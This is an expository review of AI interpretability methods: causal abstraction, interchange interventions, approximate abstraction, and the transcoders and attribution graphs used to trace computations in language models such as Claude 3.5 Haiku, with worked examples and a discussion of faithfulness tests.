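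*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the choice of test more precise. It treats an explanation as a surrogate used to answer causal questions about a system, and defines an interpretability task by which questions matter, which surrogates are allowed, and how to measure their errors. It uses "identifiability" to mean whether the answers to those questions could distinguish between the allowed surrogates. In the city example, questions about the people in the records cannot distinguish "arrests squared" from "arrests plus two for living in the south", but asking what a person's score would be if she moved south can.

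Surrogates are also common in science, where researchers often want to learn about the world and not only about a model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that this takes more than a faithful surrogate. Even if a model predicts a disease perfectly and a surrogate describes the model perfectly, the model may not work as the disease does, so the surrogate can't show what causes the disease. This extends Rudin's argument about different variables from the surrogate and the model to the model and the disease.

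### What a surrogate needs besides matching outputs

A surrogate can explain the original model's decisions only if it is right about which inputs the original depends on. To show this, a researcher has to change the inputs to the original itself. Changing a feature that is important in the surrogate should change the original's output roughly as the surrogate predicts, and changing a feature that the surrogate leaves out should make little difference. If her explanation is meant to cover combinations of inputs that are missing from her data, she has to test those too.

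A surrogate can pass these tests without working the way the black box does inside. The two programs for squaring a number would pass every such test against each other. But when squaring 3, the program that adds odd numbers reaches a running total of 4 along the way, while the one that multiplies 3 by 3 never produces a 4. Tests on inputs and outputs miss differences like this, which is one reason researchers fit substitutes to a network's individual layers.

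## A formal test of whether a simpler model keeps the right causes

Computer scientists have developed a theory of causal abstraction that defines when a simple model and a detailed one agree about the effects of interventions, including interventions on their internal parts. The theory also applies to gases and economies, but neural networks suit it best because researchers can read and set every activation exactly.

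### Simplify first or intervene first

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a set of possible values and a mechanism that determines its value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a small circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match and 0 if they don't. B₂ compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way, and the output C compares B₁ and B₂. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so C is 0. Intervening on B₂ means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value. Fixing B₂ at 0 cuts it off from A₃ and A₄, and C becomes 1.

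Let L be a detailed ("low-level") causal model and H a simpler ("high-level") one. Comparing them takes two translations. The first, τ, turns a complete state of L into a state of H, much as a physicist works out a gas's temperature from the speeds of its molecules. The second, ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Write Lᵢ for L after intervention i, and Run for the values that a model's variables take once every mechanism has done its work. H is an exact transformation of L if this holds for every intervention i that ω covers:

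τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The left side of the equation describes intervening on the detailed model, running it, and then simplifying the result. The right side describes simplifying the intervention, applying it to the simple model, and running that. For the equation to hold, both procedures must give the same result. For a gas, the first procedure could be to speed up all the molecules, follow their collisions with the walls, and add up the pressure. The second would be to raise the temperature in the gas law and calculate the pressure.

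*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduced this condition and illustrates its failure with total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which doctors believed protects against it. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and a diet that adds 20 units of HDL are the same intervention on the total, but they affect the heart differently, so no mechanism for the total can make the equation hold for both. Genetic studies have since cast doubt on whether HDL is protective, but the total would fail the test even if HDL had no effect. In Woodward's terms, the split between LDL and HDL is not conditionally irrelevant to heart disease given the total.

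### Closing a loophole

The condition turned out to be too easy to meet. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe what amounts to two systems, each with two lights. The second light copies the first in one system, while the lights in the other system are unconnected. Suppose we can intervene on the connected system only by setting the first light, and on the unconnected system only by setting both lights alike. Turning on the first light in the connected system leaves both lights on, as does turning on both lights in the unconnected system. If ω matches these interventions with each other, each system is an exact transformation of the other, even though only one contains a causal connection.

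Beckers and Halpern close the loophole by deriving ω from τ. Here τ leaves the lights as they are, so ω has to match "set the first light" in one system with "set the first light" in the other, and the two systems respond differently. Beckers and Halpern also require every state of the simple model to correspond to at least one state of the detailed model, which prevents the simple model from containing possibilities that the detailed one lacks.

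They expect a stricter notion, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. The modeller sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, ignoring any that are left over, and the values in each group determine the value of one high-level variable. In one of their examples, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either or both of two adverts. The simple model contains only the adverts, each group's total vote and who won. Running an advert is an intervention in both models. Fixing one voter's vote is an intervention only in the detailed model, because the other 32 voters in the group can still vote either way and change the total, so ω leaves it out.

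### A network that compares two pairs

The circuit with four inputs solves a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. People and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote out the weights of a small neural network that also solves it, and they use the network to illustrate constructive abstraction.

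The network takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum, p, is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. Likewise, h₃ + h₄ = q is the size of the difference between x₃ and x₄. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which works out as:

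y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 means "yes, the pairs are alike" and anything above 0 means "no". When the inputs are all 0 or 1, there are only four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Matches | Differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Differs | Matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Differs | Differs | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

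To show that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network, we match B₁ with the group {h₁, h₂} and B₂ with {h₃, h₄}. B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, which for these inputs means both are 0. C is 1 when the output unit is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) break constructive abstraction down into three operations, and all three occur here. Ignoring the second hidden layer removes variables, treating h₁ and h₂ as one variable merges variables, and counting both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as "differs" merges values. None of these operations introduces a falsehood, so the circuit is an abstraction of the network in Weisberg's sense, not an idealisation.

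### Swapping values between inputs

To test whether a simpler model keeps the right causes, researchers use an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input while setting some of its units to the values they take on another. Matching outputs alone would not show this. According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey of the field, Geiger and his co-workers were the first to apply causal abstraction to AI models in this way.

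On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so the output unit is 0.01 and the answer is "no". On (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is again "no". If we run the network on the first input but set h₃ and h₄ to their values on the second, 1 and 0, then p and q both equal 1 and the output unit drops to 0, which means "yes". The circuit predicts this, because B₁ is 0 on the first input and B₂ is 0 on the second, so they match and C is 1. The network's two ordinary answers alone would not have been enough to predict this "yes".

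The same swap rules out a rival circuit, which checks whether A₁ matches A₃ and whether A₂ matches A₄, then compares the results. This circuit gives the same answer as the original on all 16 inputs, because both answer "yes" exactly when an even number of the four values are 1. Suppose a researcher thinks the network uses the rival method, with h₃ and h₄ recording whether A₂ matches A₄. In (1, 0, 1, 1), A₁ matches A₃, and in (1, 1, 1, 0), A₂ doesn't match A₄. She therefore predicts that the swap will give "no", but the network gives "yes".

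Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. With 16 inputs to run the network on and 16 to take h₃ and h₄ from, there are 256 swaps. The correct circuit gets all 256 right and the rival gets 128, which is no better than chance. A large network has too many possible swaps to try them all, so researchers estimate the accuracy from a sample. The sample has to include many swaps that the algorithm predicts will change the output. If the algorithm predicts no change for any sampled swap, a researcher could pick units that have no effect on the output and still score 100 per cent.

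Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis with swaps that should not change the answer. The researcher states which differences between inputs a part of the network ignores. She then replaces that part's activity with its activity on other inputs that differ only in those ways, does the same throughout the network, and checks whether the network still performs as well. In the example, her hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ matter only for whether the first pair matches. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), she can therefore replace their values of 1 and 0 with the 0 and 1 they take when the first pair is (0, 1), and the output unit stays at 0.01. Scrubbing can show that a hypothesis leaves out too much. If she had picked units that do nothing, the units that matter would be in the part she claims is irrelevant, and scrubbing them would damage the network's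 performance. But scrubbing cannot show that a hypothesis includes unnecessary detail, because a hypothesis that every detail matters permits no replacements and so passes automatically.

### Why trained networks need rotating

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights in their example so that each variable in the circuit would have its own neurons. There is no reason to expect training to produce this arrangement. Features usually overlap, and each neuron carries part of several. Constructive abstraction can't handle this overlap because it puts each neuron in only one group.

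Suppose one feature, f, measures how French a text is, another, g, measures how formal it is, and a layer stores them in two neurons:

n₁ = f − g

n₂ = f + g

A text with f = 3 and g = 1 gives the activations 2 and 4. A second text, with f = 5 and g = 2, gives 3 and 7. If a researcher copies n₁ from the second text into the first, the activations become 3 and 4, which means that f is 3.5 and g is 0.5. Both features have changed, and neither has the value it has in the second text. To change only the Frenchness, from f = 3 to f = 5, she has to set both neurons, to 4 and 6.

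Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to cover such cases. They allow edits to what a mechanism produces, as well as replacing the mechanism with a fixed value. One of their examples is changing a single digit of a number. Changing the tens digit of 47 to 9 gives 97 and leaves the units digit alone, so we can treat the digits as separate variables even though the system stores only one number. They require the edits to behave like ordinary interventions. Edits to different digits must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same digit must override the first.

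A translation re-describes something without losing information, so we can always convert back. Describing a number by its digits is a translation, and so is describing the two neurons by f and g. An abstraction-under-translation is a simple model that is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the detailed model. The researcher first re-describes the network in new variables and then groups those variables.

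Going from n₁ and n₂ to f and g is a rotation by 45 degrees, apart from a change of scale. In a real layer with thousands of neurons, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns one. The researcher writes down an algorithm and chooses a layer. Training then adjusts a rotation of the layer's activity until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between inputs has the effects the algorithm predicts.

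Geiger and several co-workers applied this to a network that had learned the same-or-different task from examples. They found no set of neurons that stood for B₁ or B₂ directly, but after a rotation the circuit was an abstraction of the network. Much of the later work on language models also assumes that a linear translation, such as a rotation, is enough. Some small networks are exceptions. For example, recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activity instead of its direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

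The procedure adjusts the rotation to make the swaps succeed, so their success on the inputs it used is weak evidence. The rotation may work only for those inputs. A researcher therefore has to test it on new inputs, preferably of a different kind.

### How wrong an approximate model may be

Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that interpretability research on them aims in practice at approximate causal abstraction. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines this idea formally. One of its examples is a simple model of El Niño, which other researchers had derived from wind speeds and sea temperatures across a grid of places in the Pacific. The model's predictions of the temperatures were useful but imperfect.

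Beckers and colleagues measure how far apart the two sides of the equation are. Let u be the circumstances outside anyone's control, such as the input that the network happens to receive. The error of a simple model is:

max over i and u of distance( τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i)) )

For some number α, the simple model is an approximate abstraction within α if its largest disagreement with the detailed model, across all circumstances and allowed interventions, is no greater than α. When α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

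The frictionless plane shows how this makes "good enough" precise. On a slippery plane (μ = 0.05), the frictionless model's acceleration is wrong by at most about 0.5 metres per second squared at any tilt, so the model is an approximate abstraction within 0.5 for interventions on tilt. If we also allow covering the plane in sandpaper (μ = 0.5), the error can reach about 4.4, because a block on sandpaper barely moves at a tilt of 27 degrees.

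Someone who can say how likely the different circumstances are may prefer an average error to a worst-case error. Beckers and colleagues define one version that averages over circumstances but still uses the worst case for interventions. They define another that also averages over the ways of carrying out an intervention, because a person who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to scorch one corner and freeze the rest, even though that could produce the same average temperature. Another version, for people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones, measures the probability of an error above some size.

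The same-or-different network shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose its inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 200 instead of just 0 or 1. The formula for y still gives the right answer unless one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's, which happens only if one pair differs by 200 and the other by 1. For example, on the input (200, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes", but the output unit is 0.01, which means "no". If every input is equally likely and a researcher intervenes only on h₃ and h₄, using values that some input would produce, the three measures give these results:

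| Measure | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Worst input and worst intervention | Certain |
| Average input, worst intervention | About 1 in 100 |
| Average input, average way of making the second pair differ | About 1 in a million |

The 1 in 100 figure comes from setting the second pair's difference to 200, since about one input in a hundred has a first pair that differs by 1. All three figures are correct. A researcher who wants to describe the network's usual behaviour can ignore a one-in-a-million failure, but the worst-case figure is the relevant one if someone might deliberately choose inputs that make the network fail.

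Beckers and colleagues also connect approximation with idealisation. They suggest that we can explain the ideal gas law by first treating the collisions between particles as frictionless and elastic, which is only approximately true, and then replacing the particles' kinetic energy with temperature, which only leaves out detail. They prove that a similar two-step process is possible whenever each variable in the simple model stands for its own group of low-level variables, because there is then always an imaginary low-level system, with the same variables as the real one but different mechanisms, that the simple model abstracts exactly. This imaginary system fits Norton's definition of an idealisation as a second system that describes the target inexactly. However, its details may be very unlike those of the real system, because the theorem limits only the errors in the high-level variables.

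### What the researcher still has to choose

A researcher can use the theory to check whether a simple model is within α of a network, but she has to choose α and decide how to measure distance. Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the distance measure open, because people looking at the same data may care about different variables. The substitute that changed the scores of a French and an English word, but not the network's choice between them, has zero error if distance depends only on the choice, but not if it depends on the scores.

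She also has to choose which interventions count. If she counts only changes to the inputs, and the inputs are 0 or 1, the rival circuit that compares A₁ with A₃ is a perfect abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat LIME as such a case, where the simple model has only an input and an output. If she counts interventions on several variables at once, as Beckers and colleagues recommend, the 1 in 100 in the table becomes a certainty, because she can set one pair's difference to 200 and the other's to 1 whatever the input is.

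If she counts every possible setting of the hidden units, even the correct circuit fails. Suppose she gives the network (1, 1, 1, 1) and sets both h₁ and h₂ to 1, which no input would do. Because h₁ and h₂ are equal, the matching rule makes B₁ 1 and the circuit predicts "yes". But p is now 2 and the output unit is 0.02, so the network answers "no". Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this by limiting constructive abstraction to values that some input can produce. That is reasonable for explaining what the network does when nobody interferes with it, but a researcher who plans to control a network by pushing its activations beyond their normal range can't rely on it.

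The choice of translations is harder to settle. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for the same task. D₁ records whether A₁ and A₂ match, while D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. No variable records whether A₃ and A₄ match, but we can infer this because they match exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Redescribing the circuit in terms of whether each pair matches turns it into the original one. But intervening on B₁ now requires changing two mechanisms. Setting B₁ to 0, for example, requires fixing D₁ at 0 and rewiring D₂ so that it is 1 only when A₃ and A₄ differ.

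Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that this circuit implements the original algorithm, since the translation gives complete control over it in principle. But they deny that every true claim of this sort explains much, and almost every algorithm passes the test if researchers allow any translation at all. Their denial seems right, because someone who says that the circuit gets its answer by checking whether A₃ and A₄ match is describing something that an observer can calculate from the circuit's state but that no step in the circuit uses.

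Finally, she may have to choose between a simple algorithm that is nearly right and a complicated one that is exactly right. With inputs from 0 to 200, the network only approximately computes "are both pairs alike?" An exact description would add "unless one difference is more than 199 times the other". On the simple description, the network wrongly treats the difference of 1 in (200, 0, 1, 0) as no difference at all, but on the exact description its output is correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we can say a network misrepresents something only if we sometimes prefer the less accurate algorithm. The simple description seems better for explaining why the network succeeds at the task, and the exact one for explaining this failure.

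## How replacement models of language models are built and tested

To apply causal abstraction to a network, a researcher first has to write down an algorithm that the network might be following. Nobody has such an algorithm for most of what a language model does, so some researchers first train a substitute for the model and look for the algorithm in that. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this at the AI company Anthropic and how they tested the result.

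### Transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) contain the neurons and process each token on its own.

A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it with two equations, where x is what the MLP reads:

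z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. A feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how active the feature is. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the output for each unit of activation. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and a feature had the encoder vector (2, −1), a bias of −1 and the decoder vector (0, 3). On the input (2, 1), its activation is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so it adds (0, 6) to the output. On (0, 1), the sum is −2, so its activation is 0 and it adds nothing.

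Training adjusts the vectors to make this quantity small:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared distance measures how badly the transcoder reproduces the MLP's output, and the sum penalises feature activations so that only a few features are active on any one token. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate transcoder.

Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, have the same form but learn to reproduce their own input. They can show which features are present before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP gets from one set to the other. With transcoders, the direct effect of feature i on a later feature j at the same token is simple to calculate:

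zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder vector and eⱼ is the later feature's encoder vector. If eⱼ is (1, 0.5), the feature in the example contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the later feature. Only zᵢ depends on the text, so a researcher can learn something general about a connection without running the network. Dunefsky and colleagues did this with a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The tokens that would activate it most included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which suggests that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

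### Features that write to many layers

Networks often strengthen the same piece of information in one layer after another, and separate transcoders for each layer need a new feature each time. Using such transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this repetition because each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This design reduced the whole path to features in layer 1.

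For layer ℓ, the cross-layer transcoder computes:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

E(ℓ) contains the encoder vectors for layer ℓ, and D(k→ℓ) contains the decoder vectors with which features in layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty:

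Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The reconstruction loss sums over the layers, and y(ℓ) is the real MLP's output at layer ℓ. The penalty sums over all the features, and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoder vectors. Multiplying by this length prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking an activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so increasing the activation of an already strongly active feature adds little to the penalty.

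Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

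The shorter paths are easier to read, but they skip steps the network may actually take. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates it in a toy model.

### The full replacement model and the local one

The full replacement model uses the cross-layer transcoder in place of every MLP and keeps the original attention layers. This is a demanding test because errors in early layers change the inputs to later features, which were not trained on such inputs. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of prompts. The prompts were short passages of ordinary text where the original predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. Including easier tokens would probably have raised the figure. *Understanding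 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives about 50 per cent as the result for full replacement.

Half is impressive for a substitute with so few active features, but it is too low for someone who wants to explain a particular answer, because on many prompts the substitute would give a different one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original network on the prompt and record three things:

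- the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one
- the factors by which the network rescales the residual stream before each layer
- the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it.

Researchers hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values the original model computes for a given prompt. They also add back the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's output as a constant, called an error term. If an MLP outputs 4.0 and the transcoder gives 3.1, the error term is 0.9.

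The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, but this is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. A transcoder with random weights might output −7 instead of 3.1, but its error term would then be 11, and the total would still be 4.0.

The match also holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Similarly, a fixed correction to the frictionless model of the plane is exact at only one tilt. At 30 degrees, friction on the slippery plane reduces the block's acceleration by about 0.42 metres per second squared, and subtracting that amount makes the frictionless model exactly right. At 60 degrees, friction reduces it by only about 0.25, so the same correction is too large. To find out whether the local model works as the network does, a researcher has to make the same change in both and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues call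 the extent of the agreement "mechanistic faithfulness".

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is s's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Because attention and scaling are fixed, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU applies its threshold.

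Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is then:

A + A² + A³ + …

If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies a quarter of a third's, that path adds an eighth to the first feature's influence on the third. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes". For example, they combine three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts into one supernode.

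Researchers also measure how much of the graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit by counting how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a newer design that averaged 0.617 and 0.902 over 100 prompts. A version that chooses its active features layer by layer, with the same total number active, averaged 0.577 and 0.894. These scores measure how much the features leave out, but not whether the network uses the features as the graph implies.

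### Which interventions are real tests

Suppose a graph implies that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C, which makes token X more likely. A researcher suppresses A in the original network by changing what the MLPs output, and B's activation falls. This does little to confirm the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects like this one are "nearly forced to be confirmed". Suppressing A shifts the residual stream along A's decoder vector, and B's activation is read from the residual stream along B's encoder vector. The researcher could have calculated the fall from the transcoder's weights, and it would have happened even if the network made no use of either direction. Checking whether C and X also respond is a real test of the graph, because their responses depend on what the network's own later layers do.

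For this reason, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Haiku, treats effects on the network's output as the most important evidence. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", a result the method does not guarantee.

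Single cases don't show how often a graph is right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph (set its activation to zero) and recorded what happened to the features downstream. They compared the size of each effect with the graph's value for the influence between those two features, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This correlation is 1 if both measures rank the pairs of features in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

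A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graph shows the connections that matter most. But the comparison ignores signs, so a connection shown as excitatory would count as a success even if it were inhibitory. Each ablation also covered a range of layers in which direct effects are guaranteed, so some of the agreement probably comes from the method.

A harder test compares the whole local model with the network. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both, for instance by altering a feature in an early layer, and measured the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 that their directions are unrelated. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, this error can't be less than 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the size of the local model's effect, so most of the error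 at this stage seems to be in the direction.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction gets gradually worse, and the size can be far off, perhaps because the local model keeps the scaling factors fixed. Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but they did slightly worse on direction and more clearly worse on size. A researcher who chose a transcoder only by how well it reproduced the outputs could therefore pick a less faithful one.

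### 36 + 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In the attribution graph, some features compute the last digit while others estimate the size of the answer. A feature that Ameisen and colleagues label "_6 + _9" is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it excites features for sums ending in 5. Features for numbers near 30 and near 59 excite a feature for sums near 92, and the number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

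The intermediate "_6 + _9" feature is there for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers. Writing f for this input, we get:

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers and needs an intermediate step.

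To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their original activations. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91. If the network added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but not 91, since 6 + 6 = 12 would give 92.

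Ameisen and colleagues say that such numerology should be treated with caution, and a calculation supports them. If each intervention changed the last digit to one of the other nine at random, the "adds the remaining digit to itself" explanation would correctly predict at least one of two results about 21 per cent of the time. So the 98 is weak evidence for that explanation, and the 91 is evidence against it.

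The graph represents the network as handling the last digit separately from the size, and both answers support this. In each case the last digit changed and the 9 in front of it stayed the same. The opposite intervention also supports it, since suppressing the features for numbers near 30 or near 59 weakened the size path and left the last-digit path alone. The last digit and the size are therefore distinct variables in Woodward's sense. However, the graph doesn't show what the network does with a last digit after someone has pushed "6" to a negative value.

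Addition is also unusually easy to check, because Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. When they had only examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as thinking that a "_6 + _9" feature represented any sum ending in 5. A feature that seems to respond to harmful requests can't be checked as thoroughly, because nobody can list every case.

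### Attention, errors and hand-made groups

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One common reason for failure is that attention is held fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally", but it can't show the interesting part, which is why the network attended to that word.

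Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. An attention head (one of the units in an attention layer) gives each earlier token a score, and tokens with higher scores contribute more. If we describe both tokens by their features, the main part of the score is a sum over pairs of features:

Σ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ)

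Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the current and the earlier token, vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' vectors, and W is fixed for each head. In the "Aunt Sally" case, judging by the largest terms, the relevant heads seem to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the activations of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the word "Sally", only where those heads read them, Haiku gave generic aunt names instead.

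The drawback is that Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the effects of features through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied. Others have tried to simplify attention itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a sparse replacement for attention layers and combines it with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains GPT-2 and explains the retrained network, in which 3.4 times fewer heads account for 90 per cent of the connections between features.

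Error terms are another limit, because nothing in the graph explains them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

The groups of features are a problem too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. "Say 'during'" is therefore a group that a person put together, and its members may differ from one prompt to the next. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of this grouping, which saves labour but doesn't show that the group functions as a unit in the network.

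Finally, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried each intervention over several ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group can affect the output, but it exaggerates how reliably the group does so. Choosing the range on one set of prompts and testing it on another would be fairer.

### Features that copy neurons

Researchers elsewhere have since trained transcoders for open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transcoders for one that processes images as well as text. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many of the features were near copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for around half of all feature activity.

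In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real MLP had a similarity of about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output would change if each input changed very slightly. The features that copy neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while the other features scored only about 0.05.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both members of a pair. The MLP has 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as they do.

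They then replaced MLPs with only their most active neurons and a trained linear correction. This reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it changed the network's predictions less. Some of what a transcoder captures is therefore irrelevant to the network's predictions, and on Strevens's view an explanation of those predictions should leave it out.

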